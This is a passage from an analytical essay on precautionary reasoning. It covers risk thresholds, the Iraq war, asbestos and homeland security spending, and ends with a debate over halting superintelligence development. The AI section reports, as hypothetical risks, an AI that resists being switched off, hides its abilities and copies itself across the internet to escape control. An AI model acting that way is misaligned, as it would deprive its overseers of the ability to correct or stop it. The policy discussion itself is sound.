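| Food and Drug Administration, some food additives | Added lifetime cancer risk to someone who eats more than 90 percent of consumers do | License at no more than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Added cancer risk from a working lifetime of exposure | Well below 1 in 1,000, no regulation |
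| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person nearby | Safety goal of about 1 in 2,000,000 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of up to a thousand, and the consequences of passing one vary by agency. The Environmental Protection Agency examined a pollutant that exceeded the limit more closely, but did not automatically ban it. This is much milder than the one percent doctrine, which calls for responding to any threat that passes its threshold as if it were certain.

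Most of these tests are based on the risk to one person, so they don't show how many people will be harmed. If everyone exposed to a pollutant has a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, the expected number of cases is 0.001 when it reaches 1,000 people and 100 when it reaches 100 million. An annual figure can likewise make a long-term risk look small. Planners have often designed flood defences to withstand a "100-year flood", one with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one larger flood is 26 percent.

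Adler, a law professor, finds it hard to justify such thresholds for officials who could reason perfectly and always followed the right moral rules. Real officials have limited time, and a threshold may save them enough work to make up for the occasional mistake, but Adler finds no good method for telling which thresholds do this. A clear number might also make it easier for others to check whether an agency has obeyed its rules. Adler doubts that it helps much, because the agency must first estimate the risk, and people can dispute the estimate.

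There is still a reasonable case for using thresholds to decide what to examine first. An agency with ten thousand chemicals to review cannot study them all in depth, but it can set aside those that look least dangerous and return to them if new evidence appears or many small risks start to add up. A threshold used this way only postpones the judgement about whether a risk matters.

### Why no single number works

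The break-even probability depends on a precaution's cost and the loss it would prevent, so no fixed percentage is right for every case. Suppose a new industrial process might cause a disaster, and a government could respond in three ways. Monitoring costs 10 million dollars and would prevent a tenth of the loss. A temporary restriction costs 1 billion and would prevent half, and a ban costs 20 billion and would prevent all of it. The table gives the probability of disaster above which each response is better than the next milder one, judged by expected loss.

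| Response | If the disaster would cost 100 billion dollars | If it would cost 10 trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, compared with doing nothing | 0.1 percent | 0.001 percent |
| Temporary restriction, compared with monitoring | 2.5 percent | 0.025 percent |
| Ban, compared with temporary restriction | 38 percent | 0.38 percent |

At a probability of 1 percent, the government should ban the process if the disaster would cost 10 trillion dollars, but just monitor it if the disaster would cost 100 billion. A lower universal threshold would not solve the problem, because a government that banned everything with a 0.1 percent chance of disaster would spend 20 billion dollars to avoid an expected loss of 100 million in the smaller case.

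The same is true of Iraq. On the earlier figures of 35,000 deaths from the war and 500,000 from an attack, and ignoring the war's other effects, the war's break-even probability was 7 percent over the whole period in which it would have prevented an attack. Several more months of inspections would have done far less harm, so they were worth continuing at a much lower probability of attack. A single trigger for "acting on the Iraqi threat" hides this difference between war and inspections.

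Officials do not need an exact probability to use such a comparison. Sunstein observes that if a regulation costs 100 million dollars and its benefits are between 150 million and 5 billion, it is worth having anywhere in that range. In the industrial example, suppose experts agree only that the chance of a 100-billion-dollar disaster is between 0.5 and 3 percent. Monitoring is worthwhile throughout that range, but a ban is not worthwhile even at 3 percent. The experts' disagreement matters only for the temporary restriction, which depends on whether the chance is above or below 2.5 percent, so the government can start monitoring while it tries to find out.

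## How worst-case reasoning is abused, and what limits the abuse

A break-even calculation needs estimates, and the people who supply them often have a stake in the result. This problem can arise even when the rule is coherent. Suppose a law lets a minister stop any business activity that the minister thinks might cause a catastrophe. The law doesn't contradict itself, and a wise and honest minister might use it well. But another minister could use it to ruin an opponent's company, and nobody could show that the minister had exceeded their powers.

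The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, calls worst-case reasoning "a cheap trick to justify what you already believe". Officials can use it without being dishonest, since they may sincerely fear a threat that also justifies their budget.

### Stories that meet the trigger

If a possibility is enough to trigger a rule, anyone who can tell a frightening story can trigger it. Schneier observes that any fear that would make a good film plot will do, and that people can defend opposite policies this way. When ash from an Icelandic volcano spread over Europe in 2010, one person could warn that planes would crash if airlines kept flying, and another that patients would die if transplant organs did not arrive. Sunstein would say that the strong principle forbids both flying and grounding the planes, but in practice an official can tell one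 story and leave out the other.

The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), argues that officials increasingly ask what could possibly go wrong rather than what is likely to, and that the answer to the first question is always "everything". One of his examples is the millennium bug. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. American and British officials described the problem in dramatic terms, and some American preachers expected it to set off a global depression or worse. Little went wrong on the night, but that does not show the repairs were unnecessary, because the fault was real and programmers had spent years fixing it. The exaggeration was in concluding that faulty programs would cause society to collapse.

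Furedi also mocks a 2008 British report for a scenario in which terrorists buy genes to make a disease more virulent, comparing it to a Hollywood plot. The same report warned that a serious natural outbreak could cause a global depression because governments had not prepared for one. Covid-19 later showed that this warning deserved attention. A threat that seems far-fetched can still be real, so officials need a better test than how plausible it sounds.

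### When missing evidence counts against the suspect

Under a reversed burden of proof, a lack of evidence can count against the accused, as it did when Saddam could not prove that he had destroyed his weapons. In February 2002 a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi found almost the same argument in a Greenpeace paper on environmental hazards. Eight months before the invasion, Joe Kaplinsky pointed out in *Precaution goes to war* that Rumsfeld and a British advocate of precaution about GM crops had both warned of "unknown unknowns". Kaplinsky ended by asking how long it would be before there was a "precautionary war" in Iraq.

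The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" holds only when nobody has looked. As the political scientist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008), a search that finds nothing is evidence of absence, though not proof. After September 11, American intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. A single hidden agent might escape the FBI for years, but 5,000 almost certainly would not. An official who demands proof that there is no threat can ignore this evidence, because a failed search never amounts to proof.

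Schneier proposes instead that whoever wants a change should have to justify it. This would have put the burden of proof on the governments that wanted to invade Iraq. But it would also put the burden on a company with a new chemical, as the Wingspread signatories wanted, so his rule still allows the burden to be reversed. People can also still argue about which side is proposing the change.

### Chosen threats and hidden motives

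Officials can also apply a worst-case rule to some threats and ignore others that are just as likely. The blogger Anonymous Liberal (2006), in *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum*, considered this a worse fault than the doctrine itself. More than four years after Cheney's remark, the government inspected only a small share of shipping containers, although a nuclear bomb was most likely to enter the country through a port. It had done even less to protect chemical plants. It was also unprepared when a hurricane breached the levees around New Orleans, a disaster experts had predicted for decades. The blogger suspected that officials dropped the doctrine whenever business lobbies disliked the safety measures.

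A government that chooses which threats to apply the doctrine to can favour its friends, but applying it to every threat would not solve the problem, because the government would run out of money. Congress later required that, within five years, customs agents search every incoming container for weapons. Friedman objected that this would slow deliveries and raise shipping costs to remove a tiny risk.

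Friedman explains the choice of threats by asking who benefits from alarm. He expected the United States to spend nearly 700 billion dollars on defence in 2008, more than half of the world's total, while North Korea, Iran and Syria together spent about 10 billion a year. The Pentagon justified its plans by citing uncertainty. In its main review of 2006, for example, it listed terrorists, failed states and large foreign armies without estimating how likely any of them was to attack.

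In environmental disputes, industry has a reason to challenge alarming claims. Friedman argues that in defence, the armed services, their contractors, members of Congress with military jobs in their districts and many think tanks all gain from a sense of danger, while no organised group gains from denying it. Danger can therefore be overstated without anyone lying. Alaska's homeland security office, for example, has no reason to tell taxpayers that they would be safer if the state spent its money on snowploughs.

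Friedman concedes that a threat may get too little attention if no agency exists to publicise it, as arguably happened with terrorism in the 1990s. He also reassured readers that North Korea could not attack American shores directly and that its nuclear programme was due to shut down, but by the end of 2017 the country had tested a far more powerful bomb and missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. An agency's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

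A precaution can also serve as cover for protecting domestic producers. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) describes companies that appeal to precaution to exclude competitors who cannot afford safety tests. Friedman suspects that protectionism motivated European restrictions on GM food. Such motives are difficult to prove. When the United States challenged the European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that Europe had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. But they did not accept that its real purpose was to protect European farmers, because the public was genuinely anxious about the hormones.

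### What the spending would have to prevent

A critic can test a worst-case argument without knowing anyone's motives by working out its break-even probability. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart did this for American counterterrorism in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014). They estimated that the United States had added about 75 billion dollars a year to its domestic counterterrorism spending since September 11. They assumed, generously, that the extra money removed half of the total risk, and that older measures and a more watchful public removed another 45 percent. The table gives the number of attacks that terrorists would have to carry out each year, if there were no counterterrorism measures, to justify the extra spending.

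| Kind of attack | Loss from one attack | Attacks a year needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | 500 million dollars | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | 5 billion dollars | 30 |
| September 11 attacks | 200 billion dollars | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | 1 trillion dollars | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | 5 trillion dollars | 0.03 |

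Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the twelve years after September 11, so attacks like the one in Boston cannot come close to justifying the spending. Defenders can best reply with the bottom row, where a 3 percent chance each year of a bomb at Grand Central would be enough to justify it. Mueller and Stewart think the real chance is very small. At 1 percent a year, the extra spending would prevent an expected loss of 25 billion dollars, a third of its cost. An official who followed the one percent doctrine would treat the bomb as certain and could justify spending up to 2.5 trillion dollars.

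In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) observe that officials talk about a nuclear explosion in Manhattan but spend most of the money on much smaller threats, such as bombs made by amateurs. The worst case therefore helps to justify spending that would do little to prevent it.

The Department of Homeland Security also played down probability when it scored possible targets. It often gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences but no chance of attack would outrank a target with 50 points that terrorists were certain to attack, which would total only 70. Multiplying the two scores would have given the first target zero.

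Mueller and Stewart support some precautions, such as stronger cockpit doors, which they consider well worth their cost. Their figures leave out some of the harm from terrorism, and a study for the department suggested counting a death from terrorism as twice as bad as other deaths. But even if that doubled the loss from every attack, the spending would still have to prevent 150 Boston bombings a year to be justified.

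### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Officials sometimes say they have stopped plots that they cannot reveal. Dana Priest of the Washington Post often heard this and asked for examples that the paper could print, even in general terms, but received none. Mueller and Stewart add that police forces usually publicise their successes. They also looked at suspects who were convicted of minor offences because prosecutors lacked evidence of terrorism. None of those released after short sentences appeared in any of the 54 terrorism cases that had since come to light.

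This doesn't prove there were no secret plots, and officials may have good reasons for silence, such as protecting an informant. They may also be sincerely alarmed. Every day senior officials received the Threat Matrix, a spreadsheet of thousands of leads, and Tenet wrote that people could drive themselves crazy by believing even half of it. But when the same agency collects the evidence, judges it and receives the money, outsiders cannot tell a foiled attack from a rumour. Friedman adds that officials can release the most frightening evidence and keep the rest secret.

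### The demand for proof

Companies and governments also abuse the opposite rule, which forbids action until someone has proved harm. The best-known evidence comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of cases in which people ignored signs of danger. Its introduction opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust consisted of sharp, glass-like particles and had injured people who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later.

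Others had repeated the warning in the meantime. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, quote Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent the disease "were badly missed". They also describe a surgeon who died at 47 from a cancer caused by asbestos. He had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the London hospital where he worked. According to The Independent, officials kept assuring the public that asbestos was safe, insisted on proof of damage and accused the press of hysteria, but failed to do research that might have provided it.

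In the United States, industry groups helped overturn the 1989 asbestos ban in court, and the government did not ban the last kind of asbestos in commercial use until 2024. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S* attributes the long delay to the groups' resistance and to hostility to regulation. Not every objection to the 1989 ban was an abuse, though, because some substitutes posed a cancer risk.

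Some companies have gone further and manufactured doubt. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), cite leaked documents showing that firms recruited respected scientists and media experts to defend their products against evidence of harm. These firms never say how much evidence of harm would be enough, just as people who exaggerate a threat never say how much evidence of safety would be. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats a judgement from the first volume that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in these cases than a lack of reliable information.

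That judgement makes asbestos a weaker argument for the strong principle than it first appears. Nobody needed to act on a bare possibility, because inspectors had evidence of injuries, a plausible mechanism and workers who were breathing the dust every day. The Rio version would have ruled out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and an honest comparison of costs and benefits would probably have supported controls decades earlier. The case is much better evidence against officials who demand certainty. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* also acknowledge that some of the harms in the collection could not have been foreseen, and a rule based on early warnings would have missed those.

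### Counting false alarms and misses

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how common false alarms are in environmental and health regulation. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions and judged only four to be real false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, and actions against saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 involved real dangers, such as acid rain, and they thought the evidence on another third was still unsettled. They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

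Their definition makes a low number likely. A case counted only if regulators had acted and scientists later became highly confident that the danger did not exist. They classed mobile phones as unsettled, although most reviews had found that phones were probably harmless over less than ten years. They also excluded cases in which a precaution against one danger created another, the cases that worry Sunstein most. In effect, they put the burden of proof on anyone who says an alarm was false. Still, critics had offered these 88 cases as examples of overreaction, and many were poor examples. The earlier volume of misses cannot settle the matter either, because its editors chose cases in which warnings had proved right.

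Neither collection shows which rule does less harm when people abuse it. Suppose 100 new products have each raised some alarm, five of them would each do 40 billion dollars of damage, and restricting a product costs 1 billion. A regulator who restricts all 100 gains a net 100 billion. A regulator who waits for proof, and gets it in time to restrict four of the five, gains a net 156 billion, so waiting is better if everyone is honest.

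Now suppose that companies raise alarms about 50 harmless products made by their rivals, and hide evidence about their own products so well that the regulator can prove only one danger in time. Acting on every alarm then gains 50 billion, while waiting for proof gains 39 billion. With 100 bogus alarms, acting on every alarm gains nothing. The better rule therefore depends on which kind of cheating is easier, and this can vary by industry.

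### Independent review

Stern and Wiener propose that the US government should review security measures independently before adopting them. Their model is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House. Since 1981 it has examined the expected benefits and costs of new federal regulations, and it can return a proposal if the analysis is poor. Stern and Wiener found no similar process for counterterrorism or preventive war. They think this is odd, because the Pentagon pioneered such analysis in the 1960s before other departments took it up.

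Stern and Wiener expect supporters of preventive war to object that a review would take too long. They answer that officials can analyse likely scenarios in advance and shorten the review when delay is dangerous. In the case of Iraq, months of diplomacy left time for a review. Critics may also object that nobody can put a price on privacy or civilian deaths. Stern and Wiener reply that reviewers can describe such harms in words, because the review's main purpose is to make leaders consider all the consequences.

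Friedman is less hopeful, because he blames "bad politics, not bad analysis". The Department of Homeland Security's conduct partly supports his view. Congress's audit office told the department it was important to compare the costs and benefits of full-body airport scanners, which would cost 1.2 billion dollars a year, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that the department had done so. When the auditors asked for a similar study of container scanning, the department agreed that it would help Congress but said it would be too great a burden. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that most of the department's risk analyses deserved "only low confidence". As far as Mueller and Stewart could tell, no newspaper or broadcaster reported the committee's conclusion.

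These cases suggest that a reviewer needs the power to block a measure, which Stern and Wiener's proposal would provide. But a White House office works for the president, who in 2002 was the main advocate of the war. The National Security Council, one of the places they suggest putting the reviewer, consists largely of the officials who plan such policies. A reviewer would have relied on the same mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons, though it might at least have asked what would happen to them during an invasion.

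Friedman would rather make agencies compete. If the armed services no longer received fixed shares of the defence budget, the Army would have a reason to point out that few terrorists operate at sea. He would also have the government keep less information secret, so that outsiders could check official claims. Competition might expose some exaggerations, but it could also lead each agency to exaggerate the threats that justify its own budget.

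### Five criteria for using force

The UN's High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change reported in December 2004, more than a year and a half after the invasion of Iraq. It accepted that force might be justified before a threat was imminent, but argued that the Security Council should decide. If the Council refused, there would still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, since the threat was not imminent. If one country could attack on its own judgement, every other country could claim the same right. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan summarised the panel's criteria as five questions:

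- **Seriousness.** Is the threat serious enough to justify force?
- **Purpose.** Is the main aim to stop or avert that threat?
- **Last resort.** Has the government explored every non-military option?
- **Proportion.** Is the proposed force the minimum necessary?
- **Balance of consequences.** Is it clear that acting will not do more harm than doing nothing?

The invasion of Iraq fails the test of last resort, because inspectors were still at work. The question about purpose is meant to expose hidden motives, and a government would have to consider countervailing risks to answer the one about consequences. The question about seriousness is the easiest to abuse, because it does not specify how likely the threat must be. Annan said that states should base their claims on "reliable evidence", but someone still has to decide what is reliable. The Council also cannot enforce the criteria against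 its most powerful members. The United States and Britain invaded without its approval, and any permanent member can use its veto to protect an ally from justified action.

### Expiry dates and later review

*Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* (2019) explains that the review required by the European Commission's guidelines can lead officials to change or abolish a measure. An expiry date is a stronger limit, because the measure ends unless someone makes the case for keeping it. This suits measures that a government can lift, such as a ban on a chemical or a halt to AI training, but it does not help with a war.

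Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress attached them to 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, which it passed weeks after September 11. In 2006 it made 14 of these permanent, and it repeatedly extended the other two, one of which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection when that power came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. The expiry date forced a vote, but legislators had earlier renewed the power when the public didn't know how officials were using it.

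Reviews after the fact can also change security policy, at least for a time. Stern and Wiener report that Israel stopped demolishing the homes of Palestinian militants' relatives in 2005, after its own analysts found that the demolitions inspired more terrorism than they prevented. Israel returned to the policy in 2014, after the murder of three teenagers.

Courts seem to be a somewhat better check. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European laws and court decisions and found that legislators did not consistently follow the Commission's guidelines. Judges were more consistent and tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard before they allowed an appeal to precaution. Fifteen cases are only modest evidence, and they do not show whether the judges' decisions led to better results. Courts also have less evidence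 to review when a government keeps it secret.

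## Arguments for and against halting AI on precautionary grounds

Reviews and expiry dates work only if people can still correct a mistake. Some scientists and lawyers argue that a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to correct, so governments should restrict or halt its development before anyone has proved it dangerous. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost every mental task. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist attempts to switch it off.

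### The case for acting before proof

The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. Nobody could undo either outcome.
3. Proof of the danger may come only when it is too late to prevent the harm.
4. Governments should therefore act before they have proof.

The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) develop the second and third steps in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They think humanity may have only one chance to get superintelligence right, whereas governments can still correct their climate policies. A superintelligent system might hide its abilities, or copy itself across the internet so that there was no single machine to unplug. If power grids and banks depended on it, switching it off could cause enormous damage. They conclude that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI, based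 on the precautionary principle and the right to life. But they quote the Rio Declaration's version of the principle, which covers only cost-effective measures, so it could support a duty to halt AI only if a halt were cost-effective.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. An AI disaster could kill eight billion people, so Price suggests a much stricter standard, that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He also thinks people who dismiss the danger should bear a heavier burden of proof, because wrongly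 dismissing it would do so much harm.

Price was arguing about which risks deserve attention, in reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. A risk of 1 in 10 million may well be worth studying when the stakes are this high, since research costs little. Halting AI over a risk that small would mean using a threshold 100,000 times lower than Cheney's one percent.

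Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, appeal to maximin because nobody can reliably predict the benefits or harms of AI. They want companies to obtain a licence before developing a new system, and they consider self-improving AI a good candidate for prohibition. They support oversight during training as well as after release, citing a case in which OpenAI accidentally reversed a sign in its code and trained a language model to produce the text that people rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

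Yet Arbel and his colleagues explicitly say they do not want to ban AI research. Tokson's solo paper, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), also defends regulation rather than a halt, and concedes that the benefits of AI could outweigh its harms. The four steps therefore support taking some action before there is proof. To justify a halt, an advocate also has to show that milder measures would leave too much of the danger in place.

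### A ban with two conditions

The physicist Max Tegmark wants a halt. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them.

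The ban on superintelligence is a strong precautionary rule. It applies from the start, so opponents do not have to produce evidence of harm, and people who want to build superintelligence must remove the doubt. The Wingspread signatories did not define "precautionary measures", but here the measure is a prohibition. The rule is narrower than most strong versions in that it would not apply to other kinds of AI. Public consent is also an unusual condition for a precautionary rule.

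Read literally, a requirement for consensus that superintelligence "will" be safe is close to Brent Blackwelder's standard, which bars any risky activity until science shows that no damage will occur. Tegmark described something milder in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by Shapira. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies would submit estimates of a system's benefits and harms to the agency, and independent experts would decide whether to approve it. He compares this with nuclear power, where he says a company must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before it can start building.

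Tegmark's other example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Most of the victims were born outside the United States, where the FDA had refused to approve the drug. Tegmark wrongly said that it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, and the correct history is a stronger argument for prior approval than his version.

A licensing agency of this kind could approve a system with a small known risk even if some scientists still objected, but the ban could not end without broad consensus. Tegmark said the Statement was vague on purpose. People agreed that child pornography should be illegal before experts settled the legal definitions, and he hopes they will agree about superintelligence in the same way.

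Ball doubts that companies could meet the burden of proof. He says aviation regulators check that a plane's parts meet technical standards, such as the right metal in a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody has comparable standards for a system that can do almost anything. Saddam Hussein faced a similar problem before the Iraq war, when nobody had said what evidence would be enough to show that he had no weapons of mass destruction. Ball also thinks researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. If so, the ban could prevent people from gathering the evidence they need to lift it.

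The evidence on public support is clearer, though Tegmark overstated it when he said that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64 percent agreed with the Statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. Tegmark's figure probably includes everyone outside that 5 percent, many of whom may have had no firm opinion.

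### Whether this is the one percent doctrine again

Many of the people who want to stop AI because it might kill everyone think the risk is far above one percent, even though their demand sounds like Cheney's rule. Tegmark told Ball that without regulation there is a more than 90 percent chance that humans will lose control. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that the computer scientist David Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more.

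If there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 million lives. Someone who believes this can justify very expensive precautions by expected loss alone, without treating the 10 percent chance as a certainty.

The estimates may be wrong. Tegmark and three students calculated that a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence would fail 92 percent of the time, even in their most optimistic scenario. That is a reason to distrust the proposal, but the calculation does not cover how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence, or whether people would find a better way to control it. Survey results also vary with the question. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues describe, only a little over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

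Tokson defends the estimates by dividing the danger into parts. Experts can judge separately how likely it is that people will build superhuman AI, that it will have the wrong goals, and that it will then wipe out humanity. Each part has some precedent. For example, existing systems have pursued the wrong goals, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the total risk. If they are 50, 40 and 50 percent, the total is 10 percent, but if they are 20, 10 and 5 percent, it is only 0.1 percent, and none of those figures is obviously unreasonable. The method is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right. Experts can also be confident and wrong, as American intelligence agencies were about Iraq's weapons, although outsiders can check the arguments about AI much more easily than they could check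 secret intelligence.

Other advocates rely on possibility alone. According to Druzin and colleagues, most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely, only that nobody can rule it out. This argument faces the same objections as other worst-case rules. Manson objects that the remedy might also cause a catastrophe. A halt could leave humanity without the AI it needs to stop an asteroid or a terrible pandemic. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency. That works for moderate regulation, but after a long halt there might not be enough time to develop the necessary system.

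Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, also fails to settle whether to halt AI. If an asteroid or a reckless developer could end humanity during a halt, extinction is the worst outcome of both halting and continuing. Advocates can exclude the asteroid as too unlikely, but then they need at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

Price considers a related objection, Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone could stop almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. He accepts that the objection is reasonable but answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer for anyone who accepts those probabilities, but it bases the argument on expected loss again, rather than on the mere possibility of disaster.

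Ball puts the chance that AI will take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, and what should be done about a risk that size depends heavily on the rule applied. The one percent doctrine requires no action at that level. Price would still take the risk seriously, because it is a thousand times his aviation figure. If the disaster killed everyone, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, which could justify a great deal of safety research but not necessarily a halt.

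A halt also differs from an invasion in that a government can reverse it. Arbel and colleagues point out that later generations could still choose to speed up AI development, but could not undo extinction. A halt therefore resembles Sunstein's idea of accepting a loss now to keep options open. Still, lifting a halt would not bring back people who had died waiting for a cure, and officials who had gained control of AI might not want to give it up.

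### What people would give up

Ball thinks a ban would forbid useful systems along with dangerous ones. He imagines an AI that has solved most open problems in mathematics, speeds up several sciences and reasons about law better than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030 and does not think it would be especially dangerous, but a legal definition of superintelligence might well cover it.

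Tegmark replies that most of the benefits do not require superintelligence. He mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers discover drugs, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save more than a million lives a year. He would keep developing tools that people can control and wait twenty years for superintelligence if that made it safe. This answers much of Ball's objection if regulators can tell such tools from superintelligence, which becomes harder as general-purpose systems become more capable.

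Arbel and colleagues reply, less convincingly, that many of AI's benefits bring harms with them, since economic growth may come with unemployment and better prediction with less privacy. That is true of some benefits, but a cure for cancer would still be valuable. They are more persuasive when they argue that human life is already valuable and that people will go on inventing things without superhuman AI.

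The medical benefits of AI may also arrive more slowly than enthusiasts expect. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the claim that superintelligence would rapidly cure nearly all diseases. AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. The three researchers want to know how to make testing faster. Until testing speeds up, a short pause in building more capable models might delay cures less than Ball fears. A long pause would delay them more, especially if better models could help speed up the trials.

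Kapoor and his colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also think some of the AI industry's critics make the same mistake as its chief executives, which is to expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle in society. Because they expect capable models to remain widely available, they would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Resilience should help against hackers or an engineered virus, but it is less clear how it would help once people had lost control of a system more capable than themselves.

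In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bronwyn Howell argues that precautionary rules suit older kinds of AI better than large language models. She warns that precaution can distort priorities, protect established firms and stifle innovation, and she would regulate specific applications instead. Ball similarly prefers to control physical bottlenecks. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous viruses, whether a person or an AI designed them. Such rules could prevent much harm without a halt, but they would not stop a company from losing control of a system before releasing it. Ball would leave many other harms to the courts, though he concedes that lawsuits could not compensate anyone after human extinction.

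### Less careful developers and concentrated power

If one country halts AI development, others may continue. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight. Ball adds that the United States would be slowing itself down in a technology that matters for its security. Tegmark doubts that China would keep racing, because he thinks its leaders would not let a company build something that might overthrow them. He says Elon Musk told him that Chinese officials looked worried when Musk raised this danger, and that China issued its first AI rules within a month. This second-hand story is weak evidence for such an important prediction, but the point about motives is reasonable, since no government wants to lose control of its country.

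Winter and Bullock would rather governments prepare to regulate AI than regulate it heavily now. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and the staff to test new models. They argue that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late to build this capacity. Advocates of a halt make the same argument about timing, but Winter and Bullock use it to support a much milder precaution.

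Ball's greatest fear is tyranny. He thinks that if only an approved group may study superintelligence, that group will have a monopoly, perhaps as part of a worldwide government cartel. He imagines a society with a small elite that controls the most powerful technology, a protected middle class, and a large population with little real power, and he thinks licensing would make this more likely. Tegmark fears something similar from the opposite policy. Some signatories of the Statement worry that a few technology companies would control superintelligence and everyone else would live on their handouts. Concentrated power is therefore a possible catastrophe under either policy, and treating it as certain under only one repeats a mistake that people made with the one percent doctrine.

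Ball also expects people who dislike change to capture a regulator. A panel that included union representatives, for example, might reject a good model because it threatened jobs. He would worry much less about a body like the Supreme Court voting only on whether a model was likely to take over the world, although he would not support a law creating one. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a new system will not overthrow the US government, which puts the two closer on this narrow question than the word "ban" suggests.

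These objections affect the break-even probability. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a ten-year halt causes 10 million deaths by delaying advances that would have saved a million lives a year, but halves the risk of a disaster that would kill eight billion people. The halt then prevents more expected deaths than it causes if the probability of disaster is above 0.25 percent. The table shows how this threshold changes if the lost benefits are larger, or if development mostly moves elsewhere and the halt removes little of the risk.

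| Lives lost through delay | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50 percent | 0.25 percent |
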